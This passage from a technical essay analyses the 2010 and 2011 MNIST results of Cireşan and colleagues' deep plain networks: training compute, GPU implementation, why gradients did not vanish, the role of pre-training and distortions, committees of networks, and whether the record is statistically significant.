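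The chapter itself gives the number as "more than 2000". Its table repeats the 2010 paper's error rates and training times to the last digit, so the number most likely applies to the same runs, even though the chapter lists a newer computer and graphics card.

Two remarks in the 2010 paper allow a rough check of the figure of 2,300 passes. Cireşan and colleagues write that networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1% error after 20 to 30 passes, in less than two hours. If 30 passes of network 4 took under two hours, each took at most 240 seconds, and at least 1,700 would fit into 114.5 hours. Cireşan and colleagues also report a top speed of 5 billion weight updates per second. At that speed a pass takes 145 seconds, so at most 2,800 would fit. The figure of 2,300 lies between these limits and means three minutes per pass.

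Network 4 therefore received about 138 million distorted images during training, or 2,300 versions of each original digit, and updated all of its weights after each image. That makes 1.7 × 10¹⁵ weight updates, consistent with the paper's "more than 10¹⁵".

To compare this with other machines or other networks, it helps to count floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research organisation's database of notable AI models, uses the same unit. For each image, each weight needs about six of them:

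- In the forward pass, the program multiplies the weight by the signal on its connection and adds the product to the neuron's total.
- In the backward pass, it multiplies the weight by the error signal coming back and adds that product to a total too.
- In the update, it multiplies the error signal by the forward signal to get the correction, and subtracts the correction from the weight. (It multiplies by the learning rate only once per neuron, so that hardly counts.)

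The total for network 4 is then

6 × 12.1 million weights × 60,000 images × 2,300 passes ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁶

This estimate is accurate to within about a third. Training does not require propagating error from the first hidden layer back to the pixels, which lowers the total by 6%. Validating on all 60,000 original images after every pass, if the group did so, would add a third. The 20 to 30 passes mentioned in the paper cover only the part of training that brings the error below 1%. Multiplying by 30 passes instead of 2,300 gives 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is too low by a factor of more than 75.

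### Getting it onto the graphics card

Other researchers had already run neural networks on graphics cards. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung did so in 2004. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard ran small plain networks in 2005, and Chellapilla, Puri and Simard ran convolutional ones in 2006. None of these groups had CUDA. In 2009, Scherer and Behnke trained convolutional networks about a hundred times faster than on a CPU. They trained in batches, which suits a graphics card because it can process many images at once.

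Cireşan and colleagues trained online, so they did not have this option. All the parallel work had to come from inside a single image.

Backpropagation programs usually go back through the layers one at a time, passing the error through a layer and correcting its weights before moving on. Cireşan and colleagues' program instead completes the forward pass, sends the error back through all the layers, and then updates the weights. Each of these three steps has its own routine, so more of the work within each can run in parallel.

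In the forward pass, each neuron has to add up many products. In the second hidden layer of network 4, for example, each of the 2,000 neurons adds up 2,501 products, including the one for the bias. The program splits each sum into 79 pieces of up to 32 products, which gives 158,000 short sums that can all run independently. It would be simpler to give each neuron one thread, which is a single run of a small program on the card, but 2,000 threads would be too few to keep the card busy, and each would have a long sum to compute.

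Threads on a graphics card work in blocks, and the threads in a block share a small amount of very fast memory. Here each block has 256 threads, and each thread computes part of the sum for a different neuron. All the threads in a block need the same 32 signals from the previous layer, so the first 32 threads each copy one signal into the shared memory. A second routine then adds up the 79 partial sums for each neuron and applies the tanh function.

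This second routine leaves much of the card idle on small layers. The output layer has only ten neurons, which fit in a single block, so the card runs at 3% of its capacity while processing that layer.

The backward pass, which sends the error back through the network, uses the same weights as the forward pass but reads them in a different order. A graphics card reads its main memory quickly only if neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers. The weights are stored in the right order for the forward pass, where neighbouring threads handle neighbouring neurons of the later layer. In the backward pass, neighbouring threads handle neurons of the earlier layer, so the weights they need lie far apart and are slow to read.

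To avoid rearranging all the weights, Cireşan and colleagues had each block of threads copy a patch of 32 by 32 weights into its shared memory, reading them in the fast order, and then go through the patch in the other direction. The shared memory consists of several banks, each of which can serve only one thread at a time. If the rows of the patch were 32 numbers long, all the numbers in a column would be in the same bank and the threads would have to wait. The program therefore makes each row 33 numbers long and leaves the last place empty. This shifts each row by one bank relative to the previous one, so the threads can read a column without waiting.

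In the weight update, each thread corrects 16 weights. From each weight, it subtracts the product of the learning rate, the output of the neuron where the connection starts, and the error signal of the neuron where it ends. The corrections don't depend on each other, so this is the easiest of the three jobs to run in parallel.

### Why memory speed matters

Most of this effort went into moving numbers, because that takes longer than calculating with them. Each weight of network 4 takes up four bytes, and all of them together take up 48 megabytes. For every image, the card reads the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then reads and writes them for the update, which adds up to about 190 megabytes of traffic.

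The main forward routine moved data at an average of 115 gigabytes per second. If the other routines matched that rate, moving the weights took about 1.7 milliseconds per image, or 100 seconds per pass. A full pass lasted about 180 seconds, so more than half of the training time probably went on moving weights between the card's memory and its processors. In online training, the card uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition. Training in batches would greatly reduce the time spent moving weights, since the card could fetch a weight once and use it for many images.

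CPUs had the same problem, and their memory was much slower. Cireşan and colleagues point out that the MNIST images take up almost 50 megabytes, too much for the cache (the small, fast memory) of any processor of the time. The weights of network 4 take up about as much space and are a bigger problem, because the processor has to read all of them for every image, while it reads each image only once per pass.

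The training times in the results table also reflect how fully each network uses the graphics card. Network 4 has nine times as many weights as network 1 but took less than five times as long to train, because wide layers let the card do more calculations at once. Network 5 has 27% fewer weights than network 4 but took only 6% less time. It has more layers to compute one after another. The routine that adds up partial sums is also inefficient for neurons with fewer than 1,024 incoming connections, and almost every neuron in network 5 is just below that limit.

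The GTX 280's 40-fold speed-up over the CPU depends partly on the CPU program, which the group do not describe. If that program used only one of the processor's four cores and no instructions that process several numbers at once, a better one would have narrowed the gap. It is hard to tell by how much, because slow memory would have limited the improvement.

Distorting the training images was also too slow on the CPU. A pass over all 60,000 images took 93 seconds, 87 of them for the elastic distortions. The slowest step was the smoothing, which averaged 441 cells for every displacement. Cireşan and colleagues moved only this step to the graphics card, processing 100 digits at a time in a ten-by-ten grid, and cut the total to 9 seconds per pass. Without this change, the distortions would have added more than two days to the training of network 4.

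### The 35 errors

Many of the digits that network 4 got wrong have missing parts or strange strokes, and some are ambiguous. In 30 of the 35 cases, the correct answer was the network's second choice. If either of its top two choices counted, it would miss only five images in ten thousand.

Cireşan and colleagues print all 35 misclassified digits in a figure. Three kinds of mix-up account for 15 of them. Seven are between 4 and 9, in either direction, four are 5s that the network took for 3s, and four are between 1 and 7, despite the gentler distortions used for those two digits. The rest include 0s read as 6s and 9s read as 7s. Only a few are odd, such as an 8 for which the network's two best guesses were 2 and 3.

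### The committee of 2011

The 0.31% result of 2011 came from a committee of networks whose outputs were averaged. Averaging can correct a mistake that one network makes. Suppose one network gives a badly written 4 a probability of 0.4 of being a 4 and 0.6 of being a 9, while two others give it 0.7 and 0.3. The averages are 0.6 for the 4 and 0.4 for the 9, so the committee reads the digit correctly. This works only if the networks make different mistakes.

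Cireşan and colleagues made their networks differ by training them on digits of different widths. All MNIST digits fit the same 20-pixel box, but some people write narrow digits and others wide ones. The group made six new versions of the training set, in which every digit except the 1s is 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 pixels wide, depending on the version. They trained one network on each version and added the network that had made 35 errors, which had trained on the original widths. All seven have the same five hidden layers, and the six new ones also trained on freshly distorted images in every pass.

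They had tested the idea on small networks with a single layer of 800 hidden neurons. Seven networks that differed in little more than their random starting weights made between 62 and 72 errors each, and 56 as a committee. Seven trained on digits of different widths made between 59 and 78 errors each, but only 43 as a committee. Individually, the second seven were no better on the whole than the first, so their committee's lower error count must have come from how much their mistakes differed.

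The deep networks gave these results:

| Width of the digits in pixels | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | Original | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 52 | 45 | 44 | 49 | 36 | 38 | 35 | 31 |

None of the six new networks did better than the old one, and the network trained on the narrowest digits did much worse. The seven networks made 43 errors on average. The committee made 12 fewer than that average and four fewer than the best network. Each network counts equally in the committee, so nobody had to tune its influence.

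To classify a test digit, the program adjusts it to each of the six widths, passes each version to the network trained on that width, and passes the original to the seventh network. In training, the program does not adjust the width of ones, presumably because stretching a single upright stroke to 10 or 20 pixels would turn it into a thick bar. At test time, however, the program has no labels to show which digits are ones, and Cireşan and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. A simple rule, such as leaving very narrow digits unchanged, might work, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to devise it themselves.

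By then the group had a newer graphics card, a GTX 480, which sped up training by a factor of 50 instead of 40 and performed up to 7.5 billion weight updates per second. At that speed, 2,300 passes take about 62 hours per network, so the six new networks would have needed at least two weeks on a single card. The committee got four more digits right, leaving 31 errors, and its second choice was correct for 29 of them.

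## Why did backpropagation work in a deep plain network?

In 2010 few researchers would have expected a plain network with five or nine hidden layers to learn much from backpropagation alone. Four years earlier, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues had written in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that researchers generally found deep networks did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. They added that few people had published this result because it was negative. Cireşan and colleagues knew of two kinds of exception. Convolutional networks could be deep because they have few weights to adjust, and unsupervised pre-training had helped other deep networks.

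The failures had two explanations. Either the error signal faded before it reached the early layers, or training got stuck on a poor set of weights. The first problem should make it hard for a network to learn even its training images, while the second might let it get those right and still do badly on new ones.

### Vanishing gradients

Sepp Hochreiter, then a student of Schmidhuber's, worked out in 1991 why the signal fades. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 ++ Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013) calls this fading the "Fundamental Deep Learning Problem".

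It is easiest to see in a chain with one neuron per layer, like the two-neuron example earlier but longer. Each step back multiplies the error by a weight w and a slope f′, so over ten layers

early error = late error × w₁f′₁ × w₂f′₂ × … × w₁₀f′₁₀

The logistic function, which squashes its input to between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 0.25. If all the weights are 1, ten layers shrink the error signal to a millionth of its size or less. If each layer instead multiplied the error signal by 1.5, it would grow 58-fold, which is also a problem. The error signal keeps a usable size only if these factors are close to 1.

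In a real network, the error can take many paths back to an early neuron, and the contributions add up. Hochreiter studied recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs and so behave like very deep networks. Heckel, in *Vanishing Gradient In Recurrent Neural Models*, gives the number of products as n^(q−1) for an error that travels back q steps through n neurons. More paths can make up for small factors, so the width of the layers matters as well as their number.

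According to Fleuret's *Parameter initialization*, the gradient in an ordinary layered network vanishes exponentially with depth if the weights are badly conditioned or the neurons operate on the flat ends of their activation functions. If a network avoids both problems, it can be deep without its gradient vanishing.

### The case for pre-training

In 2006 Hinton and colleagues found a way to train a deep network without sending an error signal through all its layers. They trained the first hidden layer on its own, without labels, to model the images. Its outputs then became the training data for the second layer, and so on. They adjusted all the layers together only at the end. Their network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons. Training each layer took 30 passes through the data and a few hours. Once all the layers had been trained this way, the error rate was 2.49%. Adjusting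 them together lowered it to 1.25%, and the whole procedure took about a week.

This result did not show that deep networks need pre-training, because Hinton and colleagues did not compare theirs with a deep network that started from random weights. The backpropagation networks in the comparison had only one or two hidden layers. Hinton and colleagues also used a different algorithm from backpropagation for the joint adjustment. They had not tried distorted digits, partly because the joint adjustment was too slow.

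Bengio and colleagues directly compared training from random weights with training from pre-trained ones, using networks with three hidden layers, mostly of 500 to 1,000 neurons each. They pre-trained with either Hinton's method or auto-encoders, which learn to reproduce their own input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues then repeated the comparison at several depths in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), with up to 400 random starts for each. None of the error rates below involve distorted images.

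| Work | Hidden layers | Random starting weights | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | 1 | 1.53% | – |
| | 2 | 1.51% | – |
| | 3 | – | 1.25% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 1 | 1.9% | – |
| | 3 | 2.4% | 1.2% or 1.4% |
| Erhan and colleagues | 1 | 1.81% | 1.41% |
| | 2 | 1.77% | 1.37% |
| | 5 | failed to train | worse than with 4 layers |

Without pre-training, Erhan and colleagues' networks got worse once they had more than two hidden layers, and the results varied more from one random start to the next. With pre-training, the error fell steadily up to four layers. It was therefore reasonable to think that deep plain networks needed pre-training.

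The reason was less clear. Bengio and colleagues' three-layer network with random starting weights had a test error of 2.4%, but it got fewer than one in 10,000 of its training images wrong. One would not expect this from a network that receives no usable error signal. Bengio and colleagues suggested that the last hidden layer and the output layer acted as a wide, shallow network, which could fit the training images even if the layers below passed on a jumbled version of them. To test this, they cut the last hidden layer to 20 neurons. The training error rose to 0.59% with random weights and stayed at zero with pre-training, which suggests that the lower layers had learned little of use without pre-training. Oddly, the test error with random weights was 2.2%, no higher than before.

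Erhan and colleagues instead found evidence that pre-training works mainly as a constraint that prevents overfitting. When they compared networks that fitted the training images equally well, the pre-trained ones did better on new images. Pre-training also made networks with small layers worse. If pre-training does work this way, training on distorted images might prevent overfitting too.

But Erhan and colleagues had also trained networks with one and three hidden layers on 10 million elastically distorted digits, and pre-training still helped. Without it, three hidden layers did worse than one. They used only one random start for each setting, but the result is still the hardest to reconcile with the 2010 record. Their explanation was that the earliest training examples steer a network towards a region of possible weights that it never leaves, however many examples follow.

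### Why nine hidden layers trained anyway

Cireşan and colleagues' results suggest that lack of training time was not the main obstacle to getting started. Their networks were below 1% test error after 20 to 30 passes, or fewer than two million images. A network with vanishing gradients would learn most slowly in this early phase.

A better explanation is that their gradients never vanished. The following rough calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, supports this. It treats every neuron as linear, as if it were working in the middle of its squashing curve, where the curve is almost straight.

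- **Weights.** The starting weights are uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, so their standard deviation is 0.05/√3, or 0.029.
- **Sum.** A neuron adds up n signals, each multiplied by a random weight. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the typical size of the total grows with √n instead of n. It is 0.029 × √n times the size of the incoming signals.
- **Slope.** The stretched tanh has a slope of 1.7159 × 0.6666 = 1.14 at zero, which multiplies the total once more.

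With 1,000 neurons per layer, each layer therefore multiplies the signal by

0.029 × √1,000 × 1.14 ≈ 1.04

After nine layers, the signal is about one and a half times its original size. With 100 neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the signal by 0.33, so only 5 × 10⁻⁵ of it is left after nine layers. The signal keeps its size at about 920 neurons per layer.

The same arithmetic applies to errors propagated backward, except that n is the number of neurons in the later layer. In the network that made 35 errors, the factors from the fifth hidden layer back to the first are 0.74, 1.04, 1.28 and 1.48. Their product is 1.46, so the error signal is slightly larger in the first hidden layer than in the fifth.

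Wide layers, which need more computing power, thus kept the gradients from vanishing under this rule for the starting weights. This agrees with a 2007 chapter, quoted on a course page at SFU, a Canadian university, in which Bengio and LeCun call the difficulty of training deep networks "particularly dire for narrow networks".

In the same year as the record, Glorot and Bengio (2010) analysed the problem in the same way in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. A common rule at the time, which Erhan and colleagues also followed, was to draw the weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the previous layer. The variance of each weight is then 1/(3n). If all layers have the same width, n times the variance is 1/3, so each layer shrinks the signal to √(1/3), or about 0.58, of its size, no matter how wide the layer is.

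To keep the signal the same size on the way forward, n times the variance has to be 1, with n counting the neurons in the layer before. To keep the error the same size on the way back, n has to count the neurons in the layer after. Glorot and Bengio's compromise is

variance = 2 / (neurons before + neurons after)

For uniform random weights, this means a range of ±√6 / √(neurons before + neurons after). Between two layers of 1,000 neurons, the range is ±0.055. Cireşan and colleagues used ±0.05 without explaining why, but it was nearly ideal for layers of that width.

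This table extends the linear approximation to the other rules:

| Squashing curve | Starting weights | Neurons per layer | Factor per layer | After nine layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched tanh | ±0.05 | 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| Stretched tanh | ±0.05 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.00005 |
| Ordinary tanh | ±1/√n | any | 0.58 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary tanh | Glorot and Bengio's rule | any | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | ±1/√n | any | 0.14 | 0.00000003 |

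Real factors are somewhat lower, because the curves flatten as the inputs get larger. Glorot and Bengio used a slightly different measure and found about 0.5 for ordinary tanh with the common rule and 0.8 with their own. Even at 0.8 per layer, 13% of the signal would remain after nine layers.

Erhan and colleagues' networks used the logistic curve and the common rule, so they belong in the last row. With five hidden layers, the error signal would shrink by a factor of more than 2,000 between the fifth layer and the first. In a network built like Cireşan and colleagues', with layers of 1,000 neurons, it would grow slightly. This difference probably explains much of why Erhan and colleagues' five-layer networks failed to train while Cireşan and colleagues' nine-layer network made 44 errors.

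Glorot and Bengio also explain why the early layers are not the only ones affected. The correction to a weight depends on both the signal coming forward and the error coming back. In the early layers the signal is strong but the error is weak, and in the late layers the reverse is true. If the layers are equally wide, the two effects cancel, and the corrections start out about equally small in every layer. They observed this in their experiments before training changed the weights.

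The logistic curve has another drawback. At the start of training, the last hidden layer's outputs are of little use for telling the classes apart. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the network therefore learns to rely on the output neurons' biases and pushes the last hidden layer's outputs towards zero. A logistic neuron outputs zero at the flat lower end of its curve, where hardly any error gets through to the layers below, whereas a tanh neuron outputs zero in the middle of its curve, where the slope is steepest. On artificial images of overlapping shapes, a logistic network with four hidden layers got out of this state by itself after about 100 passes, but one with five never did.

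On MNIST, Glorot and Bengio trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons without pre-training or distorted images. The error rate was 2.21% with the logistic curve, 1.76% with tanh, and 1.64% with tanh and their own starting rule. So others besides Cireşan and colleagues got a network of this depth to train, and much of the improvement came from replacing the logistic curve. The starting rule mattered much more on the artificial shapes, where it lowered the tanh network's error from 27% to 16%.

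One of Erhan and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict this explanation. They replaced the weights in each layer of a pre-trained network with new random weights that had the same spread of sizes. If pre-training helped only by giving the weights a good size, these networks should have done as well as the pre-trained ones. With two hidden layers, their error rate was 1.69%, compared with the usual 1.77% and 1.37% with pre-training. Pre-training evidently does more than set the size of the weights. But Erhan and colleagues reported this test only for one and two hidden layers, where the shrinkage has little chance to compound, so it doesn't explain why their five-layer networks failed.

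This depended less on computing power than the calculation for wide and narrow layers suggests. Cireşan and colleagues' layers were wide enough to train with a fixed range of ±0.05 for the starting weights, which would have severely hampered training in a narrower network. With a range of ±0.16, however, a network with 100 neurons per layer would also have a factor of 1.04, without extra computation. A narrow network might still make more errors for other reasons, but vanishing gradients at the start of training need not be one of them.

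Slow machines also do not fully explain why the experiment had not been done by 2006. An ordinary processor, at a fortieth of the graphics card's speed, would have needed about three days for the first 20 to 30 passes, less than half the time that Hinton and colleagues spent on their network. That would have been too short to set a record, but long enough to show that a deep plain network could get below 1% error without pre-training.

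### Unnecessary or useless?

The 2010 record shows that a deep plain network can do without pre-training if it has enough labelled images, which distorted copies can supply. Pre-training might still have helped. Cireşan and colleagues did not pre-train a copy of their best network, so nobody knows whether that copy would have made fewer than 35 errors. They called pre-training promising "especially for small training sets".

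Later work supports the first claim. Glorot et al., in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, replaced the squashing curve with a rectifier, which outputs zero for a negative total and passes a positive one through unchanged. The rectifier has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input, so it has no flat upper end. With large labelled datasets, their deep networks reached their best performance without pre-training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) lists several other groups that had trained deep networks from random weights by then, and concludes that top results did not require pre-training. These groups used carefully scaled starting weights, improved versions of gradient descent or convolutional networks. Cireşan and colleagues used at most the carefully scaled starting weights.

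Pre-training was still useful. The same 2013 paper reviews published results and concludes that pre-training, when combined with the newer techniques, still made networks easier to train and better on new data. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) likewise reports that it usually gives better results on new data than a random start. Schmidhuber, whose group set the record without it, wrote in 2013 that combining the two kinds of learning can still help in many applications. Two years after the record, *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) still defends the older view that deep networks are inherently harder to train, using the same kind of comparison between depths that Erhan and colleagues had made.

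Pre-training has its clearest advantage when labels are scarce. A photograph or a scanned page costs almost nothing to collect, but someone has to be paid to label it. If 60,000 images of digits were available but only a few hundred had labels, a network could learn common strokes and shapes from all the images during pre-training, and would then need the labels only to link these to the ten digits. Ordinary backpropagation could use only the labelled images and distorted copies of them.

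Pre-training without labels helps only if the structure of the inputs is related to the answer. For digits it is, because images of the same digit look alike. Bengio and colleagues also tried two tasks where the connection is weaker. Pre-training made practically no difference in predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from measurements. It lowered the error in predicting returns on cotton futures from 43.0% to 35.8%, but letting the first layer also learn from the labels during pre-training lowered it further, to 31.4%.

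Training on distorted images has a similar limitation. In *Experience in Training (Deep) Multi-Layer Perceptrons to Classify Digits*, Hocke and Martinetz (2012) objected that the 2010 method needs a vast number of artificial examples. They added that people know how to distort a digit without turning it into something else, but may not know how to do the same with other kinds of data. They looked to pre-training to avoid the need for extra images, but in their first tests on MNIST their error rates were still well above those of Cireşan and colleagues.

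## What produced the low error, and how firm is the record?

Training on distorted images lowered the error more than the network's size and depth did, although a small network could not have made full use of those images. The best network made 35 errors, half as many as the best earlier plain network, and chance can't explain that difference. Chance can easily explain its lead of four errors over the previous record.

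### Distortions compared with size and depth

Cireşan and colleagues did not change one ingredient at a time in 2010. Their 2011 committee experiments come closer to doing so, because they include small networks trained both with and without distorted images. Each small network has a single hidden layer of 800 neurons and about 0.68 million weights, an eighteenth as many as the deep network. The table shows the number of errors on the test set. Every figure is an average over seven networks, except the 35, which is from a single network.

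| Training digits | Small network, no distortions | Small network, distortions | Deep network, distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original widths | 180 | 69 | 35 |
| Original widths and six adjusted widths | 155 | 67 | 43 |

In the first row, distortions reduce the errors by a factor of 2.6, and the larger and deeper network reduces them by another factor of 2.0. Ratios are fairer than differences here because distortions removed 111 errors, leaving only 69, of which the larger and deeper network removed 34.

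The second row is a better comparison because it has one network for each digit width in all three columns. Its factors are 2.3 and 1.6. The deep network beat the small one at all seven widths, so the benefit of size and depth is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison may slightly exaggerate that benefit, since the small networks were trained with milder distortions. For example, their digits were rotated by up to 12.5 degrees, while the 2010 recipe allows 15.

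### The missing experiment

The table has no deep network trained without distortions. Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2011 that distortions "proved essential" to stop networks of up to 12 million weights from overfitting, but they gave no error rate for such a network trained without them.

The nearest substitute for the missing figure comes from Glorot and Bengio's network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, which had an error rate of 1.64% on undistorted digits. This is only a rough guide, because the training differed in other ways. But if the missing figure is about 164 errors, a deep network without distortions is hardly better than a small one, which makes 180, and adding distortions to the deep network cuts its errors by a factor of 4.7.

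The credit therefore depends on the order in which one adds the ingredients:

| Order | Effect of distortions | Effect of size and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Distortions first | errors divided by 2.6 | errors divided by 2.0 |
| Size and depth first | errors divided by 4.7 | errors divided by 1.1 |

Other experiments also suggest that extra neurons and more varied training images depend on each other to lower the error. When Yadav and Bottou trained plain networks with one hidden layer on undistorted digits, all the networks with 300 to 1,100 hidden neurons did about equally well.

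Extra images are of limited use unless the network also has more neurons. *Fast, simple and accurate handwritten digit classification* (2014) describes experiments with "extreme learning machines", networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. With distorted training images, these networks repeatably reached 0.62% error, and 0.57% at best. But when distorted copies made the training set ten times larger, the networks needed more than 20,000 hidden neurons to get below 0.7%.

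One result contradicts this account. O'Shea (2015), in *Massively Deep Artificial Neural Networks for Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained networks with nearly the same layers as those of 2010 on undistorted digits and reported an error of 0.72% for the best one. If that is right, size and depth alone achieve about as much as distortions alone. The result is hard to rely on, though, because the paper grew out of an undergraduate dissertation and its text is inconsistent. It gives 72 errors and then refers to "the 34 misclassified digits", and the lowest test error at any point is 0.40% in the text but 0.7% in the table. It also calls the networks restricted Boltzmann machines, a type used in pre-training, so they may not have been plain networks with random starting weights.

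### Long training and the choice of distortions

Distortions take many passes through the training data to lower the error rate. A small experiment in cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, part of an online collection of reimplementations, trains a plain network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons on a laptop. Without distortions, the error rate levels off at 2.0% to 2.2% within 15 passes. With distortions, it is 3.87% after the first pass and stays below 2% only from the sixth. It reaches 1.17% after the fifteenth pass and is still falling when training ends.

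The same page credits Cireşan and colleagues with an error rate of about 1.6% for their best network without distortions. The number is plausible, but the 2010 preprint contains no such experiment. The page also gives the speed-up from the graphics card as 24-fold, while the preprint gives it as 40-fold, so the page isn't a safe source for the missing error rate.

Updating the weights after every image, or every few images, may also matter. Yadav and Bottou got a plain network down to 1.6% error on undistorted digits only when it updated its weights at least once every five images.

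Networks trained with simple distortions have reached error rates below 1%. Schmidhuber mentions 0.95% for plain backpropagation with small image shifts as the only distortion, but does not describe the network. The extreme learning machines got below 0.8% with shifts of one or two pixels. Shifting an image needs no special procedure, unlike the elastic distortions of 2003.

The elastic distortion settings also make a large difference. In one 2011 experiment, seven small networks with different distortion settings made between 55 and 94 errors, compared with 62 to 72 for the seven with identical settings. The best setting was a smoothing width σ of 6 and a strength α of 30, which bends the digits a little less than the usual α of 36. The worst was σ = 4.5 and α = 42, which gives rougher and stronger bends. Choosing the settings badly could therefore add more errors than Cireşan and colleagues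 eliminated by going from their smallest deep network to their best one.

### Depth or width?

Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that performance "clearly profits from adding hidden layers and more units per layer". Their five networks support this only for the two changes combined, because depth and width both increase at every step from network 1 to network 4.

Network 5, the only one that separates them, made 44 errors with nine layers of 1,000 neurons. Network 3 made 41 with four layers that taper from 2,000 neurons to 500, although it has a quarter fewer weights. More than doubling the number of layers did not help, at least with layers of this width, but a difference of three errors is too small to show that it hurt.

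The small networks of 2011 made 69 errors on average, and network 1, with two hidden layers and about twice as many weights, made 49. Multiplying the weights by nine after that brought the errors down to 35. Each step cut the errors by about 29 percent, but the second required a much larger increase in weights.

### The committee experiments

The 2011 paper describes six committees of seven small networks each. The committees vary in whether the training images were distorted and in how the seven networks differed from one another.

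| Experiment | Distortions | Difference between the networks | Errors per network | Average | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Starting weights | 172–191 | 180 | 170 |
| 2 | No | Width of the digits | 137–179 | 155 | 131 |
| 3 | Yes | Starting weights | 62–72 | 69 | 56 |
| 4 | Yes | Choice of training and validation images | 68–82 | 73 | 53 |
| 5 | Yes | Distortion settings | 55–94 | 74 | 49 |
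| 6 | Yes | Width of the digits | 59–78 | 67 | 43 |

(The original tables label the committee's error rate "Average". It is the error rate of the averaged outputs, not the average of the seven error rates.)

In experiment 1 the committee made only 6% fewer errors than its average member. The networks had all learned from the same images, so they presumably made mostly the same mistakes. The reduction was 19% in experiment 3, where each network trained on its own random distortions, and 36% in experiment 6. The networks in experiment 5 were on average the worst of the four groups trained on distorted images, but their committee was the second best because their mistakes differed more.

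Neighbouring committees, such as those with 56 and 53 errors, are too close to rank. The trend across all six is more convincing than the difference between any two neighbours.

Experiment 6 also counts against the idea that the low error required a deep network. Seven shallow networks with about 4.8 million weights in total made 43 errors, one fewer than the network with nine hidden layers and about as many as the record-setting convolutional network of 2003. Cireşan and colleagues called this the best result reported for such a simple architecture. A researcher who had a good set of distortions but did not know how to train a deep network could have achieved most of the reduction in error by averaging the outputs of shallow ones.

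### Is 35 errors better than 39?

Cireşan and colleagues called their 0.35% error rate "significantly better" than the earlier 0.39% and 0.40%. Ranzato and colleagues had been more cautious about their own improvement on the 0.40% record.

The 10,000 test digits are a sample of all the digits people might write. A network with a true error rate of 0.35% would make 35 errors on average in samples of this size, but the number would vary from one sample to the next. Its standard deviation is

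√(10,000 × 0.0035 × 0.9965) ≈ 5.9 errors

About 95% of samples would fall within two standard deviations, so the result is best read as 35 ± 12 errors, or 0.23% to 0.47%. The old record is well within that range.

If two systems make n₁ and n₂ errors on separate sets of digits, the difference between their error counts has a standard deviation of about √(n₁ + n₂). For 35 and 39 errors this is 8.6, about twice the difference of four. If the two systems were equally good, the newer one would still make at least four fewer errors about a third of the time.

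The table shows this calculation for several comparisons. A ratio of about 1.7 is the usual minimum for calling one system better with 95% confidence.

| Comparison | Errors | Difference divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best deep network and the 2006 record | 35, 39 | 0.5 |
| Deep committee and the 2006 record | 31, 39 | 1.0 |
| Network 4 and network 1 | 35, 49 | 1.5 |
| Best deep network and the 2003 plain network | 35, 70 | 3.4 |

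This test is too strict for systems that read the same 10,000 digits, because the digits that both get right or both get wrong tell us nothing about which is better. The McNemar test uses only the digits on which they disagree. Suppose a digits defeated only the old system and b defeated only the new one. The ratio is then

(a − b) / √(a + b)

In the lecture *Convolutional neural networks for hand-written digit recognition*, which also shows the 35 misclassified digits, Hinton says that whether 30 errors are significantly better than 40 depends on which errors the two models make. In his first example, the models share 29 errors, leaving 11 made only by the worse model and 1 made only by the better one. The difference between these two counts, divided by the square root of their sum, is 10/√12, or 2.9, which is strong evidence that the better model is superior. In his second example, the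 models share only 15 errors, leaving 25 and 15, and the ratio falls to 10/√40, or 1.6, just short of the significance threshold.

For 35 errors against 39, a − b is 4. If the new network made no mistake that the old one had avoided, the ratio would be 4/√4, or 2, which passes. A single new mistake would lower it to 4/√6, or about 1.6, which fails. Even with no new mistakes the evidence would be weak, since four coin tosses all come up heads about 6% of the time. It is also very unlikely that there were none. Only eight digits were on all four of the error lists that Keysers compared, and a fully connected network and a pre-trained convolutional one surely disagreed on more than four digits.

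The 2010 network matched the best earlier methods, but there is no good evidence that it beat them. The evidence is equally weak for the following year's "substantial improvement" from 35 errors to 31, which is again a difference of four.

The improvement over the plain network of 2003 is clearly statistically significant. The ratio is at least 3.4, because any errors that the two networks share would raise it. It would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for about 150 comparisons, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. This comparison is the relevant one for judging what more computing power could do for an old method.

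### Would a second run have made 35 errors?

The calculations so far account for chance in the choice of test digits, but training is also random. Cireşan and colleagues trained their best network only once on digits of the original width. In experiment 3, changing only the starting weights of the small networks gave a standard deviation of about four errors. If the deep network varied as much, a repeat could easily have made 39 errors, which would only have equalled the old record.

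The six additional networks from 2011, which have the same layers, come closest to a repeat. They made between 36 and 52 errors, and the two trained on the widest digits made 36 and 38. This suggests that the result of 35 errors was not just luck, although it was the lowest of the seven.

The 2010 record was the lowest of five test results, and picking the best of several makes a method look a little better than it is. The bias is probably small here, because the best result came from the largest network, which most people would have expected to do best.

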